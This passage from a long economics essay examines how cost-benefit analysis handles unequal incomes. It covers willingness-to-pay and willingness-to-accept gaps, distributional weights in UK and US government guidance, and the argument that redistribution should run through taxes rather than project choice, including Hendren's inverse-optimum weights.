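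This theory explains large gaps for homes and landscapes, but it does not explain why people value a coffee mug so differently when they own it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs to half their subjects at random and then let everyone trade. Because the assignment was random, about half the mugs should have been sold to someone who valued them more. Subjects traded far fewer, even after they had chances to learn. In one experiment, the median owner wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

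Getting a free mug makes people slightly richer, but for someone with $1,000 to spend this should raise WTA above WTP by less than 1 per cent. Kahneman and colleagues instead attribute the gap to an endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. Another explanation is that both sides try to avoid a bad deal, so sellers hold out for the shop price while buyers look for a bargain. If so, a high WTA is weaker evidence of how much an owner would suffer from the loss.

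Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, combined studies that measured both willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) for the same good. On average, WTA was 3.28 times WTP. The ratio was 5.09 for health and safety and 6.23 for environmental goods. It was lower for ordinary private goods and when people had experience valuing the good in real markets. Hypothetical questions and weak survey methods did not fully explain the gap.

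Ratios of this size can easily change a decision. Suppose residents would together pay $1 million to protect a wetland and so, at the environmental ratio, would want $6.23 million to give it up. A company that cares only about profit could make $3 million by building there. Under the test, the wetland should stay if the residents own the right to it and go if the company does. The same is true for any profit between $1 million and $6.23 million. The analyst therefore has to decide on other grounds who has the better claim to the wetland before using the test.

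### What quasi-linear utility removes

All these faults disappear if everyone has quasi-linear utility, as Whitfill and Slocum assume in their method for training language models. As long as people have enough money to make the payments, each dollar that changes hands then takes one unit of utility from the payer and gives one unit to the recipient. Each state's frontier is a straight line:

Ann's utility + Ben's utility = value of the outcome to both + total money

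The lines for different outcomes are parallel and never cross, so the test picks the outcome with the larger number on the right-hand side. Because numbers have a consistent order, there are no reversals or cycles. Money payments change demand only for the good that serves as money, so the Boadway paradox also disappears. WTP equals WTA, and it no longer matters who holds the right.

The assumption has this effect because it sets η to 0. If Clara and Ben have the same utility function, the total in dollars then equals the total in utility, so there is no bias towards the rich to correct. But the gap between WTP and WTA is evidence against the assumption, as are the surveys and the cash experiment.

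Blackorby and Donaldson's condition can make sums of money consistent even when η is not 0. If Clara and Ben had identical logarithmic preferences over ordinary goods, they would spend each extra dollar in the same way. Compensating variations for changes in the prices of those goods would then add up without contradiction, even though an extra dollar would still be worth ten times as much to Ben as to Clara.

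## How do distributional weights work, and which governments use them?

Quasi-linear utility makes sums of money consistent by assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody. An analyst who uses distributional weights drops that assumption and multiplies each person's gains and losses in money by a number that is higher for people with lower incomes before adding them up. Anyone who accepts a social welfare function and a value of η can calculate the weights.

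### From a social welfare function to a weight

A utilitarian adds up everyone's utility. If a person with income y gains a small amount of money x, the total rises by about u′(y) × x, so each dollar counts in proportion to its marginal utility. To get a convenient scale, we can divide by marginal utility at some reference income R:

weight = u′(y) / u′(R)

With an isoelastic utility function, u′(y) is y^(−η), and the formula becomes:

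weight = (y / R)^(−η)

A person at the reference income has a weight of 1, and a person with half that income has a weight of 2^η.

These weights remove the distortion in WTP. A person who gains g in utility will pay about g / u′(y), and multiplying this by the weight gives g / u′(R). The denominator is now the same for everyone, so the weighted total is the sum of the utility gains, expressed in dollars valued at the reference income.

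The street closure shows the effect. Clara, who earns $200,000, would gain $300, and Ben, who earns $20,000, would lose $200. The table uses a reference income of $40,000.

| η | Clara's weight | Ben's weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +$100 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.41 | −$149 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | −$340 |
| 1.25 | 0.13 | 2.38 | −$436 |
| 1.3 | 0.12 | 2.46 | −$455 |
| 1.4 | 0.11 | 2.64 | −$496 |

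As before, the closure fails once η exceeds about 0.18. The last three values all come from official guidance or advice to governments, and all three give the same result.

The reference income changes the size of the total but not its sign. At a reference income of $100,000 and η = 1.3, every weight is 3.3 times as high and the total is about −$1,500. The ranking of projects also stays the same, as long as the analyst weights every effect.

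If an analyst weights only some of the costs and benefits, the reference income can decide the result. Suppose Ben values a clinic at $200 and it costs taxpayers $400. An analyst who weights the benefit but not the cost will approve the clinic at a reference income of $40,000, because Ben's $200 becomes $492. She will reject it at a reference income of $20,000, because his benefit stays at $200. Leaving the cost unweighted treats all taxpayers as if they had the reference income.

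The formula is also accurate only for small changes. In the earlier example, which used η = 1, Ben would pay at most $10,000 to keep his home and would want at least $20,000 in compensation for losing it. His weight is 2, so his weighted loss is $20,000 if the analyst uses WTP and $40,000 if she uses WTA. The utility he loses is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is worth about $27,700 at the reference income. For large changes, it is safer to calculate everyone's utility before and after the change.

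### Extra priority for people who are worse off

A prioritarian applies a transformation f to each person's utility before adding up. A dollar then raises the total in proportion to:

f′(u) × u′(y)

The new term, f′(u), is smaller for people who are better off, so the weights fall faster as income rises. If the transformation is the square root, and utility is logarithmic with its zero at an income of $1 a day (as in the work of Ferranna and colleagues), Clara's utility is 6.3 and Ben's is 4.0. A utilitarian counts a dollar to Ben ten times as much as a dollar to Clara, and the prioritarian counts it between 12 and 13 times as much.

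This second figure depends on where we set the zero point for utility. If we set it at an income of $10,000 a year, Clara's utility is 3.0 and Ben's is 0.7, and the prioritarian counts his dollar 21 times as much as hers. The utilitarian's ratio is still ten, because the zero point does not affect the size of anyone's gain.

An analyst can approximate the prioritarian's extra concern for people who are badly off by setting the formula's exponent higher than η. An exponent of 1.5 could mean that she thinks η is 1.5, or that she thinks η is 1 and gives badly off people extra priority.

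### Weights that correct and weights that favour

Acland and Greenberg think that officials should use "utility-weights", which correct WTP for the falling marginal utility of money, but not "equity-weights", which express an additional concern for the wellbeing of people who are poor or disadvantaged. They consider utility-weights necessary if cost-benefit analysis is to measure total wellbeing.

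Some defenders of the unweighted total call it a rough proxy for wellbeing. Acland and Greenberg reply with the example of a policy that gives a corporate attorney $100 and costs a custodial worker $90. The net $10 is a poor estimate of the gain to society, and the error is in the same direction in every similar case. A rough measure would be much easier to defend if its errors were random.

Their objection to equity-weights is about who should make moral judgments. In their view, total wellbeing and its distribution are two separate goals. Officials should report the effect of a policy on each, and decision makers who answer to voters should decide how much of one to give up for the other. An equity-weighted total combines the two before the decision makers see them. For example, if officials count Ben's wellbeing twice as heavily as Clara's, these two policies get the same score:

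| | Clara's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing | Total wellbeing | Equity-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +10 | −4 | +6 | +2 |
| Policy B | −4 | +3 | −1 | +2 |

Policy A produces more wellbeing but takes some from the worse-off person. Policy B makes the two people more equal but results in a lower total. A minister who sees only the last column cannot tell the policies apart.

This is a strong argument against publishing an equity-weighted total by itself, but a weaker one against publishing it beside the other figures, since a minister could then see all of them. Acland and Greenberg report that Matthew Adler, the legal scholar who defends the Bernoulli axiom, draws the same distinction they do but chooses one set of weights for both purposes. A prioritarian would add that a plain sum of wellbeing isn't morally neutral either, because it gives a unit of wellbeing the same importance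 whoever receives it.

Even perfect utility-weights would correct only for income. Acland and Greenberg imagine two people with the same income, the same preferences and the same WTP for a fishing trip, one of whom enjoys it more. The weights treat their gains as equal. This error is less worrying than the income-related error the weights remove, because there is no obvious reason that rich people would be consistently harder or easier to please than poor people.

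Weighting also changes what the total means. An unweighted total of +$100 for the street closure means that Clara could compensate Ben and still gain. The weighted total of −$455 doesn't show whether she could, which is why Acland and Greenberg say that analysts applying the Kaldor-Hicks test must not use weights. But the town would benefit from looking at both numbers, which together suggest that it should close the street only if Clara compensates Ben.

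### Measuring in something other than money

Analysts can also respond to the bias in WTP by keeping equal weights and asking how much healthy life people would give up, rather than how much money. Healthy years are distributed more equally than dollars, so the sum should favour the rich less.

We can apply this to the street closure, using logarithmic utility that equals zero at $1 a day. Clara's gain is worth about two hours of healthy life to her, and Ben's loss is worth about 22 hours to him. The closure therefore fails by about 20 hours, a result we can reach without choosing a distributional weight.

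But measuring gains in hours of healthy life in effect gives them distributional weights. On these assumptions, a healthy day contains about 1.6 times as much utility for Clara as for Ben, because she has more money to enjoy it with. The same gain in utility would therefore come to fewer hours for her than for him. Adding up the hours gives the same result as a prioritarian calculation in which the transformation f is the logarithm. Some people would welcome that, but it follows from the choice of unit rather than from any argument about fairness.

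Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) examine the proposal in general in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* (a numeraire is the good used to measure the value of everything else). They point out that "unweighted" analysis in fact uses equal weights, and that equal weights cause similar problems whatever the unit.

If the unit is a year of life, an extra year counts the same whoever gets it, so ten more years for someone who would otherwise die at 30 are worth no more than ten for someone who would otherwise die at 85. Many people who like counting life years do so because they think everyone is equally entitled to a long life, but the total doesn't reflect how equally those years are distributed.

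Measuring benefits in healthy life favours healthy people, just as measuring them in dollars favours rich people, because people who have plenty of a unit tend to offer more of it. Someone with forty healthy years ahead of her can easily give up a week of healthy life for a quieter street, while someone with two years left may want the quiet just as much but be unwilling to give up more than a day.

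Nor does a new unit remove the contradictions in the compensation test. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that two people with identical preferences can generate a cycle merely by exchanging lives. Say that Gina and Hugo both have the utility function ln(income) + ln(years of life), and start as follows:

| | Income | Length of life |
|---|---|---|
| Gina | $20,000 | 80 years |
| Hugo | $80,000 | 76 years |

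A reform makes Gina and Hugo swap places. Out of her new income, Gina would pay up to about $58,900 for the change, and Hugo would need $56,000 to compensate him for it, so the reform passes by about $2,900. Society is now the same as before except that Gina and Hugo have each other's positions, so a second reform that swaps them back also passes by the same amount.

The same thing can happen when the unit is years of life. If one person has $40,000 and 40 years and the other has $38,000 and 80 years, an exchange passes by about 1.9 years in either direction.

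Fleurbaey and Hammitt conclude that an analyst can be sure of avoiding cycles only by using weights that change with people's circumstances. Fixed weights for each person, or for each race or gender, are not enough. Weights based on current income work for small changes. In an exchange as large as Gina and Hugo's, even these would fail if the analyst set them beforehand, because the person who would gain is always the poorer one and so has the higher weight. Comparing total utility before and after the exchange gives the right answer, which is that the total doesn't change.

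Some economists propose adding up years of happiness, as people report it in surveys. Fleurbaey and Hammitt classify this as a form of weighted analysis because it uses a type of utilitarian social welfare function. They think it is too narrow to reflect the range of views in public debate, and prefer to let the user choose the function. A government that accepts utilitarianism can set this objection aside, but it would still have to trust that people's answers are comparable.

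### One value for every life

Many governments already use implicit weights when they value safety. Suppose Clara would pay $2,000 to lower her risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and Ben would pay $200. A regulator who uses the average for both values each reduction at $1,100, which corresponds to a VSL of $11 million. This has the same effect as multiplying Clara's WTP by 0.55 and Ben's by 5.5.

In general:

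hidden weight = value used for everyone / the person's own WTP

Ben's hidden weight is ten times Clara's, the same ratio that explicit weights would give with η = 1. The ratio depends on how fast WTP for safety rises with income. With the income elasticity of 0.6 found in some American studies, the ratio would be only about four.

An analyst who also applies distributional weights corrects for income twice. At η = 1.3 and a reference income of $40,000, Ben's $1,100 becomes about $2,700 and Clara's becomes about $136, so the same reduction in risk counts 20 times as much for Ben as for Clara. To avoid this, the analyst can either weight what each of them would actually pay or use the average without weights.

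The hidden weight applies only to the risk of death. If the safety rule raises prices, a dollar of cost to Ben counts the same as a dollar of cost to Clara. A regulator who uses one VSL and no other weights therefore accounts for differences in income when valuing reductions in the risk of death, but not when adding up costs.

### The United Kingdom

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the standard guidance for British officials, includes a formula for distributional weights. The Treasury shortened and restructured the guidance in February 2026. Departments must follow the guidance when they propose significant public spending, and they also use it to assess regulations. It explains how officials should compare options, but ministers make the decision.

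As Freeman and Groom describe the formula, the weight for a group of people is:

weight = (national median income / the group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are "equivalised", meaning adjusted for household size. The exponent is close to the 1.26 that Layard and colleagues estimated from wellbeing surveys.

For most decisions, the weights are much less extreme than Clara's and Ben's. If the national median is £30,000, a region with a median of £24,000 gets a weight of 1.34 and a region with a median of £36,000 gets 0.79. A project in the richer region would need benefits about 69 per cent larger to get the same score as one in the poorer region. That difference is enough to change many close decisions, but it wouldn't justify a bad project.

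Freeman and Groom considered distributional weights while reviewing the Treasury's discount rate, the rate at which officials reduce the value of later costs and benefits. Ministers wanted to know whether projects that help particular regions should have their own discount rate. Of the 70 people who answered Freeman and Groom's survey, 57 per cent said no and 24 per cent said yes. Freeman and Groom also said no, because they think the discount rate should reflect only timing and risk. They recommend weighting the benefits and costs themselves to account for differences between regions.

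Freeman and Groom find that departments use the existing weights inconsistently. They want every appraisal to show the unweighted total. If a project affects rich and poor people very differently, they want the appraisal to show the weighted total too, which officials now treat as optional.

They argue that the Treasury already weights people by income whenever it discounts. The discount rate includes the growth rate of consumption multiplied by η, because people in the future will probably be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them. At the 2 per cent growth the Treasury assumed before the review, consumption per person doubles in about 35 years. With η = 1, this term alone makes an extra pound for the average person at that date count half as much as one for the average person today.

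By comparison, a pound that goes today to someone with twice the median income counts in full if the department leaves out the weights, and as 0.41 of a pound if it uses them. Leaving them out is the same inconsistency that Stanton criticised in climate models. There is still a mismatch if the department uses them, because the exponent is 1.3 for comparing people alive today and 1.0 for comparing people at different dates. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, which would give a weight of 0.42 in either case.

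They describe the exponent in the weights as a measure of aversion to inequality, and say that 1.25 places 2.4 times more weight on the "wellbeing" of someone with half the income. This conflates two ideas that Acland and Greenberg separate. If 1.25 is the rate at which marginal utility falls, the extra weight applies to the poorer person's money, and each unit of wellbeing counts the same for everyone. A minister who wanted to give extra weight to the poorer person's wellbeing would need an exponent above 1.25.

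Lowering the exponent from 1.3 to 1.25 would make little practical difference. In the two-region example, the richer region would need benefits 66 per cent larger instead of 69 per cent. Using the weights every time would change far more decisions.

The technical annexes to the review identify another mismatch. The weights compare a group with the national median, but the discount rate depends on growth in average consumption. The average is higher than the median because a few people have very large incomes, and the two can grow at different rates. Freeman and Groom therefore want to use the national average as the reference for both.

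They also simulate a population with an income distribution like Britain's and divide it into fifths. For each fifth, they compare the weight from the current formula with the average of its members' individual weights. Both columns use an exponent of 1.3, and the individual weights compare each person with the national average.

| Fifth of the population | Average of individual weights | Current formula |
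|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 4.08 | 2.72 |
| Second | 1.93 | 1.51 |
| Middle | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Richest | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Much of the gap comes from the difference in reference incomes, which raises every weight by about 26 per cent and so does not affect comparisons between the fifths. But the poorest fifth's weight is a further 16 per cent too low, because the formula bases the whole group's weight on its median member. At low incomes, weights rise steeply as income falls, so the group's poorest members have much higher weights than its median member.

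If a neighbourhood has two people with incomes of £10,000 and £30,000, and the reference income is £40,000, their individual weights are 6.1 and 1.5. If a project benefits them equally, the correct weight for the neighbourhood is 3.8, but a formula based on their average income of £20,000 gives 2.5. If only the richer neighbour benefits, the correct weight is 1.5, so the formula's weight is too high. An analyst therefore needs to know who within a group will benefit, not just the average income of the region.

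Regions may also fall behind or catch up during the life of a project. If average income grows by 1.5 per cent a year nationally and by 0.5 per cent in one region, an exponent of 1.25 implies the region's weight should rise by about 1.25 per cent a year. After 30 years it would be about 45 per cent higher than at the start. Freeman and Groom suggest allowing for this, but they accept that the Treasury would first need a practical way to forecast regional incomes. For a small project, the forecasts would probably take more effort than they are worth.

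According to the University of York (2026), Freeman's employer, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They lowered the main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent and promised to review it every five years. HM Treasury revised the Green Book on 28 October 2026, and its note on the revision mentions only changes to discounting.

### The United States

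Federal agencies in the United States follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance on regulatory analysis. The 2003 version has no formula for weights. Under it, agencies should describe distributional effects separately so that decision makers can consider them together with economic efficiency.

Acland and Greenberg cite this passage in support of keeping total wellbeing and its distribution apart. It supports their case against equity-weights, but the circular measures efficiency in unweighted dollars, so it doesn't support their other recommendation, to correct those dollars for the diminishing marginal utility of money. They also complain that the government had called for analysis of distributional effects without giving concrete guidance.

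On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden told OMB to propose procedures that would take account of who gains and who loses from regulations. In November 2023 OMB issued a revised circular that allowed but did not require agencies to use weights. It set the elasticity at 1.4, so a group with half the reference income would have a weight of 2.6. Fleurbaey and Hammitt saw the revision and the British guidance as signs that official practice was at last likely to change.

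The American change lasted less than 15 months. On 31 January 2025, President Trump directed OMB to revoke the revised circular and reinstate the 2003 version (Executive Order 14192). Under that version, an agency that analysed the street closure would report a net benefit of $100 and note separately that the gain goes to a rich person and the loss to a poor one. It would not have to estimate how much more Ben's $200 matters to him than Clara's $300 matters to her.

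## Should unequal incomes be handled by weights or by taxes and transfers?

An official who cares about Ben as much as anyone does may still leave out distributional weights, because she thinks the government should choose projects by their totals in dollars and help poorer people through taxes and cash benefits. This is the most serious argument against weights, because its supporters accept that a dollar matters more to Ben than to Clara and claim only that taxes and benefits are a cheaper way to act on that.

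### How much waste weights can justify

*On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980) summarises two objections that the economist Arnold Harberger made to distributional weights in 1978. He argued that large weights can justify very inefficient projects, and that they can imply that marginal tax rates should fall as income rises, which the public considers unfair.

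Harberger (2008), in *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, illustrates the first objection with a project that brings $500 to people with an average weight of 1.5 and costs $1,000 to people with an average weight of 0.5. The weighted benefit is $750 and the weighted cost is $500, so the project passes by $250, although half of what the losers give up reaches nobody. In general, a project passes if:

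losers' cost / gainers' benefit < gainers' weight / losers' weight

Weights of 1.1 and 0.9 would do little harm, but they wouldn't help the poor much either. With η = 1, Ben's weight is ten times Clara's, so the government should accept a project that costs her $1,000 and gives him $101. With η = 1.3, he would need to gain only $51. Equitable Growth mentions a related worry, the "tyranny of the poor", that effects on people with very low incomes could far outweigh effects on everyone else.

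A utilitarian could reply that $101 helps Ben more than $1,000 helps Clara, but a cash transfer would help him even more. Harberger supposes that collecting and delivering money uses up a third of it, including the losses that arise when taxes discourage work. A transfer would then turn $1,000 from the losers into about $667 for the gainers, so the government should reject the project that gives them only $500. By the same reasoning, he would accept a project that costs $900 and delivers $600, since it also wastes a third. On his argument, then, a government should accept some waste to help the poor, but no more than a transfer would cause.

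The second objection is weaker. A higher tax rate in one bracket discourages work in that bracket and also collects more from everyone above it. Few people are above the high brackets, so a planner who uses weights may set lower marginal rates there, and the rich can still pay a larger share of their income in tax. In one of Harberger's examples, the marginal rate falls from 30 to 22 per cent, while the average rate rises from 15 per cent at $40,000 to 21.2 per cent at $200,000.

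### Taxing away the difference

*Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proved the stronger result that, under certain conditions, a government that can adjust its income tax never needs weights to choose projects, however much it cares about equality.

To see why, suppose a town has equal numbers of people like Clara and people like Ben, and can afford one of two programmes.

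| | Benefit to Clara | Benefit to Ben | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | $300 | $50 | |
| Programme B | $50 | $150 | |
| A, with $250 more tax on Clara and $100 paid to Ben | $50 | $150 | $150 |

Weights with η = 1 favour B. But the town could choose A and change its taxes so that Clara and Ben are as well off as under B, with $150 left over. It could then share the $150 between them, making both better off than under B.

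The new tax does not discourage work any more than programme B would. If Ben raised his income to Clara's level, he would lose $100 of benefits under B, and he would lose the same $100 under A with the new tax. In the general proof, the government adds the benefit b that a person receives at income z to that person's tax:

new tax(z) = old tax(z) + b(z)

Everyone then has the same choices as without the programme, and the government collects the whole benefit as revenue. The best programme is therefore the one with the largest total benefit minus cost, with every dollar counted equally.

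Kaplow and Shavell's *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (1994) applies the same reasoning to law. High earners keep 69 cents of each extra dollar if they pay 30 per cent in tax and an inefficient legal rule transfers another 1 per cent of their income to the poor. A 31 per cent tax with an efficient rule would leave them with the same 69 cents, and so the same incentive to work, without the waste the inefficient rule causes.

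In their longer example, accidents cost each person an average of $1,000 a year under an efficient rule, in which people pay for the harm they cause. A redistributive rule sets higher damages for rich defendants, so the average cost ranges from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone with $100,000. Each extra dollar of income adds 1.5 cents to a person's accident costs, which discourages work as much as a 1.5-point rise in the tax rate. The rule also makes the rich too careful and the poor too careless, which costs an average of $250 per person if incomes are spread evenly over the range.

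The government could instead keep the efficient rule, raise its tax rate from 20 to 21.5 per cent, and raise the payment to someone with no income from $2,000 to $2,500. Everybody would be as well off as under the redistributive rule, and the government would have an extra $250 per person. Legal scholars call this the double-distortion argument, because the redistributive rule distorts both work and care, whereas the tax distorts only work.

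Kaplow and Shavell add that lawsuits are a haphazard way to help the poor. Most people never go to court, and where the parties have a contract, prices usually adjust to cancel the transfer. If a law gives tenants a valuable new right, for example, landlords can raise the rent.

### What income taxes cannot see

The offsetting tax works only if the tax authority can identify who gained. Hylland and Zeckhauser list several cases in which it can't. Benefits may depend on ability, which the government does not observe, rather than on income. They may also go to only some of the people at a given income. If a programme helps only half the people who earn $20,000, an income tax cannot take money from that half to compensate the rest.

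Such differences can favour programmes for the rich. Hylland and Zeckhauser imagine two programmes that each reach half of every income group, one mainly benefiting the rich and the other mainly benefiting the poor. If the programmes' total benefits are about equal and taxes offset the average difference between income groups, the government should choose the programme for the rich, because the rich can more easily bear the risk of being left out.

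The argument also assumes that people notice how a legal rule affects their reward for working. Kaplow and Shavell regard this as an empirical question, and see no reason to think that people would underestimate the effect rather than overestimate it. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* treats such misjudgment as a possible exception, along with tax evasion and preferences that vary with income. If high earners can hide their income from the tax authority but not the size of their house, a legal rule based on house size may reach money that an income tax cannot.

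Recent theory supports a limited version of the case for taxes. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) find that when people differ in both earning ability and tastes, the government should leave goods markets undistorted if those tastes meet certain conditions. Otherwise, what people buy may reveal a need that their income does not. An income tax treats two people who earn $20,000 the same, even if one spends half of it on medicine.

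### Transfers that nobody makes

A government that could offset a loss through taxes may not do so. Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that society decides on taxes and programmes together, and acknowledge that real governments make their decisions one at a time. If the town chooses programme A and doesn't change taxes, Ben gets $50 instead of $150.

The legal scholar Zachary Liscow therefore argues that unweighted analysis steers public goods to the rich. Suppose a city builds one free park a year, and a park adds as much to wellbeing in a poor neighbourhood as in a rich one. Richer residents would pay more for it, so a city that chooses sites by WTP will build in the rich neighbourhoods first. To offset this, it would have to raise taxes on the rich each time, which few cities do. Liscow and Sunstein, in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, note that scholars have written much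 about the limits of cost-benefit analysis for regulation but hardly anything about its limits for government funding. As Bar-Gill's distinction implies, the bias is most harmful in funding decisions, because general taxes pay for the projects.

Voters may also support help in kind that they would not support in cash. In Harberger's example, a father pays $50,000 a year to keep his miserable son at Yale. The son says he could live happily on a Pacific island for less than $20,000, but the father will presumably refuse, because he is paying for an education and not for his son's happiness. Harberger thinks taxpayers have the same motive for much social spending, and proposes counting what they would pay to meet other people's basic needs instead of weighting the recipients' gains. If taxpayers would fund housing but not an equal cash grant, an analyst who rejects the housing because cash would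 be better may leave the poor with neither.

Kaplow and Shavell reply that if courts redistributed much, legislators would notice and could presumably reverse it. If legislators did offset every change, weights would only create waste. But if legislators ignore the distributional effects of individual projects, which seems more likely for a park or a bus route, the people who lose from unweighted decisions are not compensated.

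### Who should do the weighting?

The legal scholar David Weisbach treats the choice as a problem of how to organise government. A government may want to maximise social welfare overall without asking every agency to do so separately. A tax authority can see people's total income and set one tax schedule for everyone, while a transport agency sees only the effects of its own roads. If ten agencies each favour the poor without knowing what the others have done, they may redistribute too much or help the same people repeatedly.

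*Efficiency without Apology* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) recommends that analysts preserve a "core" analysis without distributional weights as a standard measure of efficiency. David Greenberg later proposed utility-weights with Acland. The 2020 paper also says there is a strong case for including the marginal excess tax burden, the loss that arises when taxes change people's behaviour. If a clinic costs $400 and raising the money discourages $100 worth of useful activity, its full cost is $500.

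Hemel (2025), a legal scholar, thinks analysts should count both the costs and the benefits of redistribution or ignore both, and that the choice depends on political conditions, such as whether officials answer to voters. Boardman and colleagues' core analysis fails this test because it counts the waste that progressive taxes cause but not the benefits of redistribution. Governments accept some of this waste because progressive taxes take more from people who can spare the money, so leaving out that benefit makes public spending look worse than it is.

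In *Factoring Equity into Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Adler (2021) proposes that agencies publish a standard analysis alongside weighted ones that use a range of weights. Like Acland and Greenberg, he wants policymakers to settle the moral questions, though he considers the choice of utility function one of them. His proposal does not address Weisbach's point about coordination.

### Hendren's inverse-optimum weights

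Hicks insisted that economists count the cost of compensating the losers. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates this cost and finds that, once it is counted, even a pure Kaldor-Hicks test should give more weight to the poor.

Suppose the government cuts taxes by $1 for everyone who earns about $20,000. It loses $1 for each person who already earns that amount, but other people will change their earnings to qualify. Those people gain almost nothing, because they were nearly indifferent between the two incomes, but the change affects how much tax they pay. The cost of delivering $1 at income y is therefore:

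g(y) = 1 + revenue lost because people change their earnings

Hendren multiplies each person's gain or loss by g at that person's income and adds up the results. If taxes didn't affect anyone's earnings, g would be 1 at every income, and the result would be the ordinary unweighted sum.

A tax cut at one income attracts some people who would have earned more, which reduces revenue, and some who would have earned less, which raises it. The net effect depends on how many people are in each group. Hendren used every US income tax return for 2012 to measure the distribution of incomes and tax rates. He found that, on balance, these responses reduce revenue when the tax cut is at an income below about $43,000 and raise it when the cut is at a higher income. This pattern does not depend on exactly how strongly people respond to taxes.

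To calculate the weights, he took the strength of the response from earlier studies. He assumed that most taxpayers' earnings rise by 0.3 per cent when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1 per cent. For low earners, he also allowed for the earned income tax credit, a payment that tops up low wages. When the credit becomes more generous, more people start work to claim it, which adds about 9 per cent to its cost.

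The resulting weights fall from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to about 0.65 at the top. Taking a dollar from the top can therefore deliver only $0.57 (0.65 / 1.15) to the bottom, while taking a dollar from the bottom can deliver about $1.77 to the top.

The name "inverse-optimum" comes from tax theory. Economists usually choose weights and work out the best tax schedule, but here they start with the actual schedule and work out which weights would make it the best. The American tax schedule would be optimal for a government that valued a dollar to the poorest people 1.77 times as much as a dollar to the richest. A utilitarian with η = 1 would value a dollar to Ben ten times as much as a dollar to Clara, so they would want more redistribution.

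We can apply the weights to the street closure, which would give Clara $300 and cost Ben $200. If Clara has the weight at the top and Ben the weight at the bottom, the total is:

0.65 × $300 − 1.15 × $200 = −$35

The closure passed the unweighted test by $100, but it fails this one. The government could leave the street open, cut Clara's taxes by $300 at a cost of $195, and raise Ben's taxes by $200, which would bring in $230. Both would be as well off as with the closure, and the government would have $35 left over. The closure is therefore an inefficient way to help Clara at Ben's expense, even though nobody would propose this alternative.

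Clara would have to gain $354 for the closure to pass Hendren's test, much less than the $2,000 needed to pass a utilitarian test with η = 1. Between Clara and Ben, Hendren's weights have the same effect as utilitarian weights with an η of about 0.25.

They also give a better estimate of the limit Harberger was looking for. If the costs fall on people at the top of the income distribution and the benefits go to people at the bottom, his project that costs $1,000 and delivers $500 fails by $75, and the one that costs $900 and delivers $600 passes by $105.

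Hendren uses the weights to compare whole economies, as Kaldor and Hicks wanted to do. Average American household income grew by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012, but most of the growth went to the highest-income households. If the government had used taxes to share the growth equally, each household would have gained about $15,000. Average income was also roughly $2,000 higher in the United States than in Austria or the Netherlands. But if the United States had used taxes to copy either country's income distribution, people at every income level would have been worse off than their counterparts there.

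The method is exact only for small changes, so it is less reliable for these larger comparisons. It also assumes that tax changes don't affect wages, and it cannot compensate people with the same income who gain or lose different amounts. The weights also differ between countries. Hendren cites estimates for France that are close to zero for the highest incomes, which would mean that tax cuts for this group nearly pay for themselves.

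Hendren's result is consistent with that of Hylland and Zeckhauser, who count every dollar equally, because the two results apply to different kinds of benefit. Suppose a programme gives Ben a benefit worth $100 that he would keep if he earned more, such as cleaner air. A tax cut worth $100 to him would cost the government $115, because it would lead some people to earn less. The programme avoids that extra $15, so Hendren's weight correctly counts the benefit as $115. If the benefit is a discount that shrinks as income rises, it discourages work as much as the tax cut would. The programme then also costs the government $15 in lost revenue, so the benefit should count as only $100.

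### Cost-benefit tests for taxes and transfers

If governments leave distribution to taxes and transfers, they cannot judge those taxes and transfers by unweighted cost-benefit analysis. The White House has nevertheless applied it to many of them. Leiserson (2026) explains in *Reforming regulation* that the standard method counts a transfer as zero net benefit, because one side's gain cancels the other's loss. Usually only administrative and compliance costs remain, so most rules that raise revenue or expand benefits appear to do more harm than good.

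In 2024 the US Treasury announced several measures against a tax avoidance strategy that some large partnerships used, and expected them to raise over $100 billion in ten years. The Trump administration later proposed to reverse one part of the plan. Its analysis found only one material economic effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs for businesses, and gave no value to the revenue. The two figures do not cover exactly the same measures.

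Leiserson reports that roughly half of the rules subject to White House review between 2002 and 2023 were about taxes and transfers. He proposes to exempt tax rules and those for programmes such as Social Security, Medicare and food assistance, and to let agencies decide what analysis would be useful. Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, quotes a related article in which Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant accept that economic analysis can help officials judge whether a rule is worth its compliance costs, but object to a framework that "sets aside the transfers that are the reason for these regulations".

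This objection should persuade supporters of unweighted analysis as well as its critics, because the supporters' case for ignoring distribution when choosing roads and safety rules depends on another part of government being free to consider it. Hendren's weights would not solve the problem. They value a dollar to people at each income at exactly what it costs to deliver it to them, so any small change to the tax schedule that balances the budget scores zero. Officials would still have to judge whose dollars matter more to decide whether the change is worth making.

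### When each side is right

For a small project that affects only Clara and Ben, the answer depends on how many dollars Clara gains or loses for each dollar at stake for Ben. The table uses Hendren's ratio of 1.77 and assumes a utilitarian with η = 1.

| Clara's dollars for each of Ben's | If the project helps Ben and harms Clara | If the project helps Clara and harms Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.77 | Accept | Reject |
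| 1.77 to 10 | Accept only if the government would not make a transfer instead | Accept only if the government will compensate Ben |
| More than 10 | Reject | Accept |

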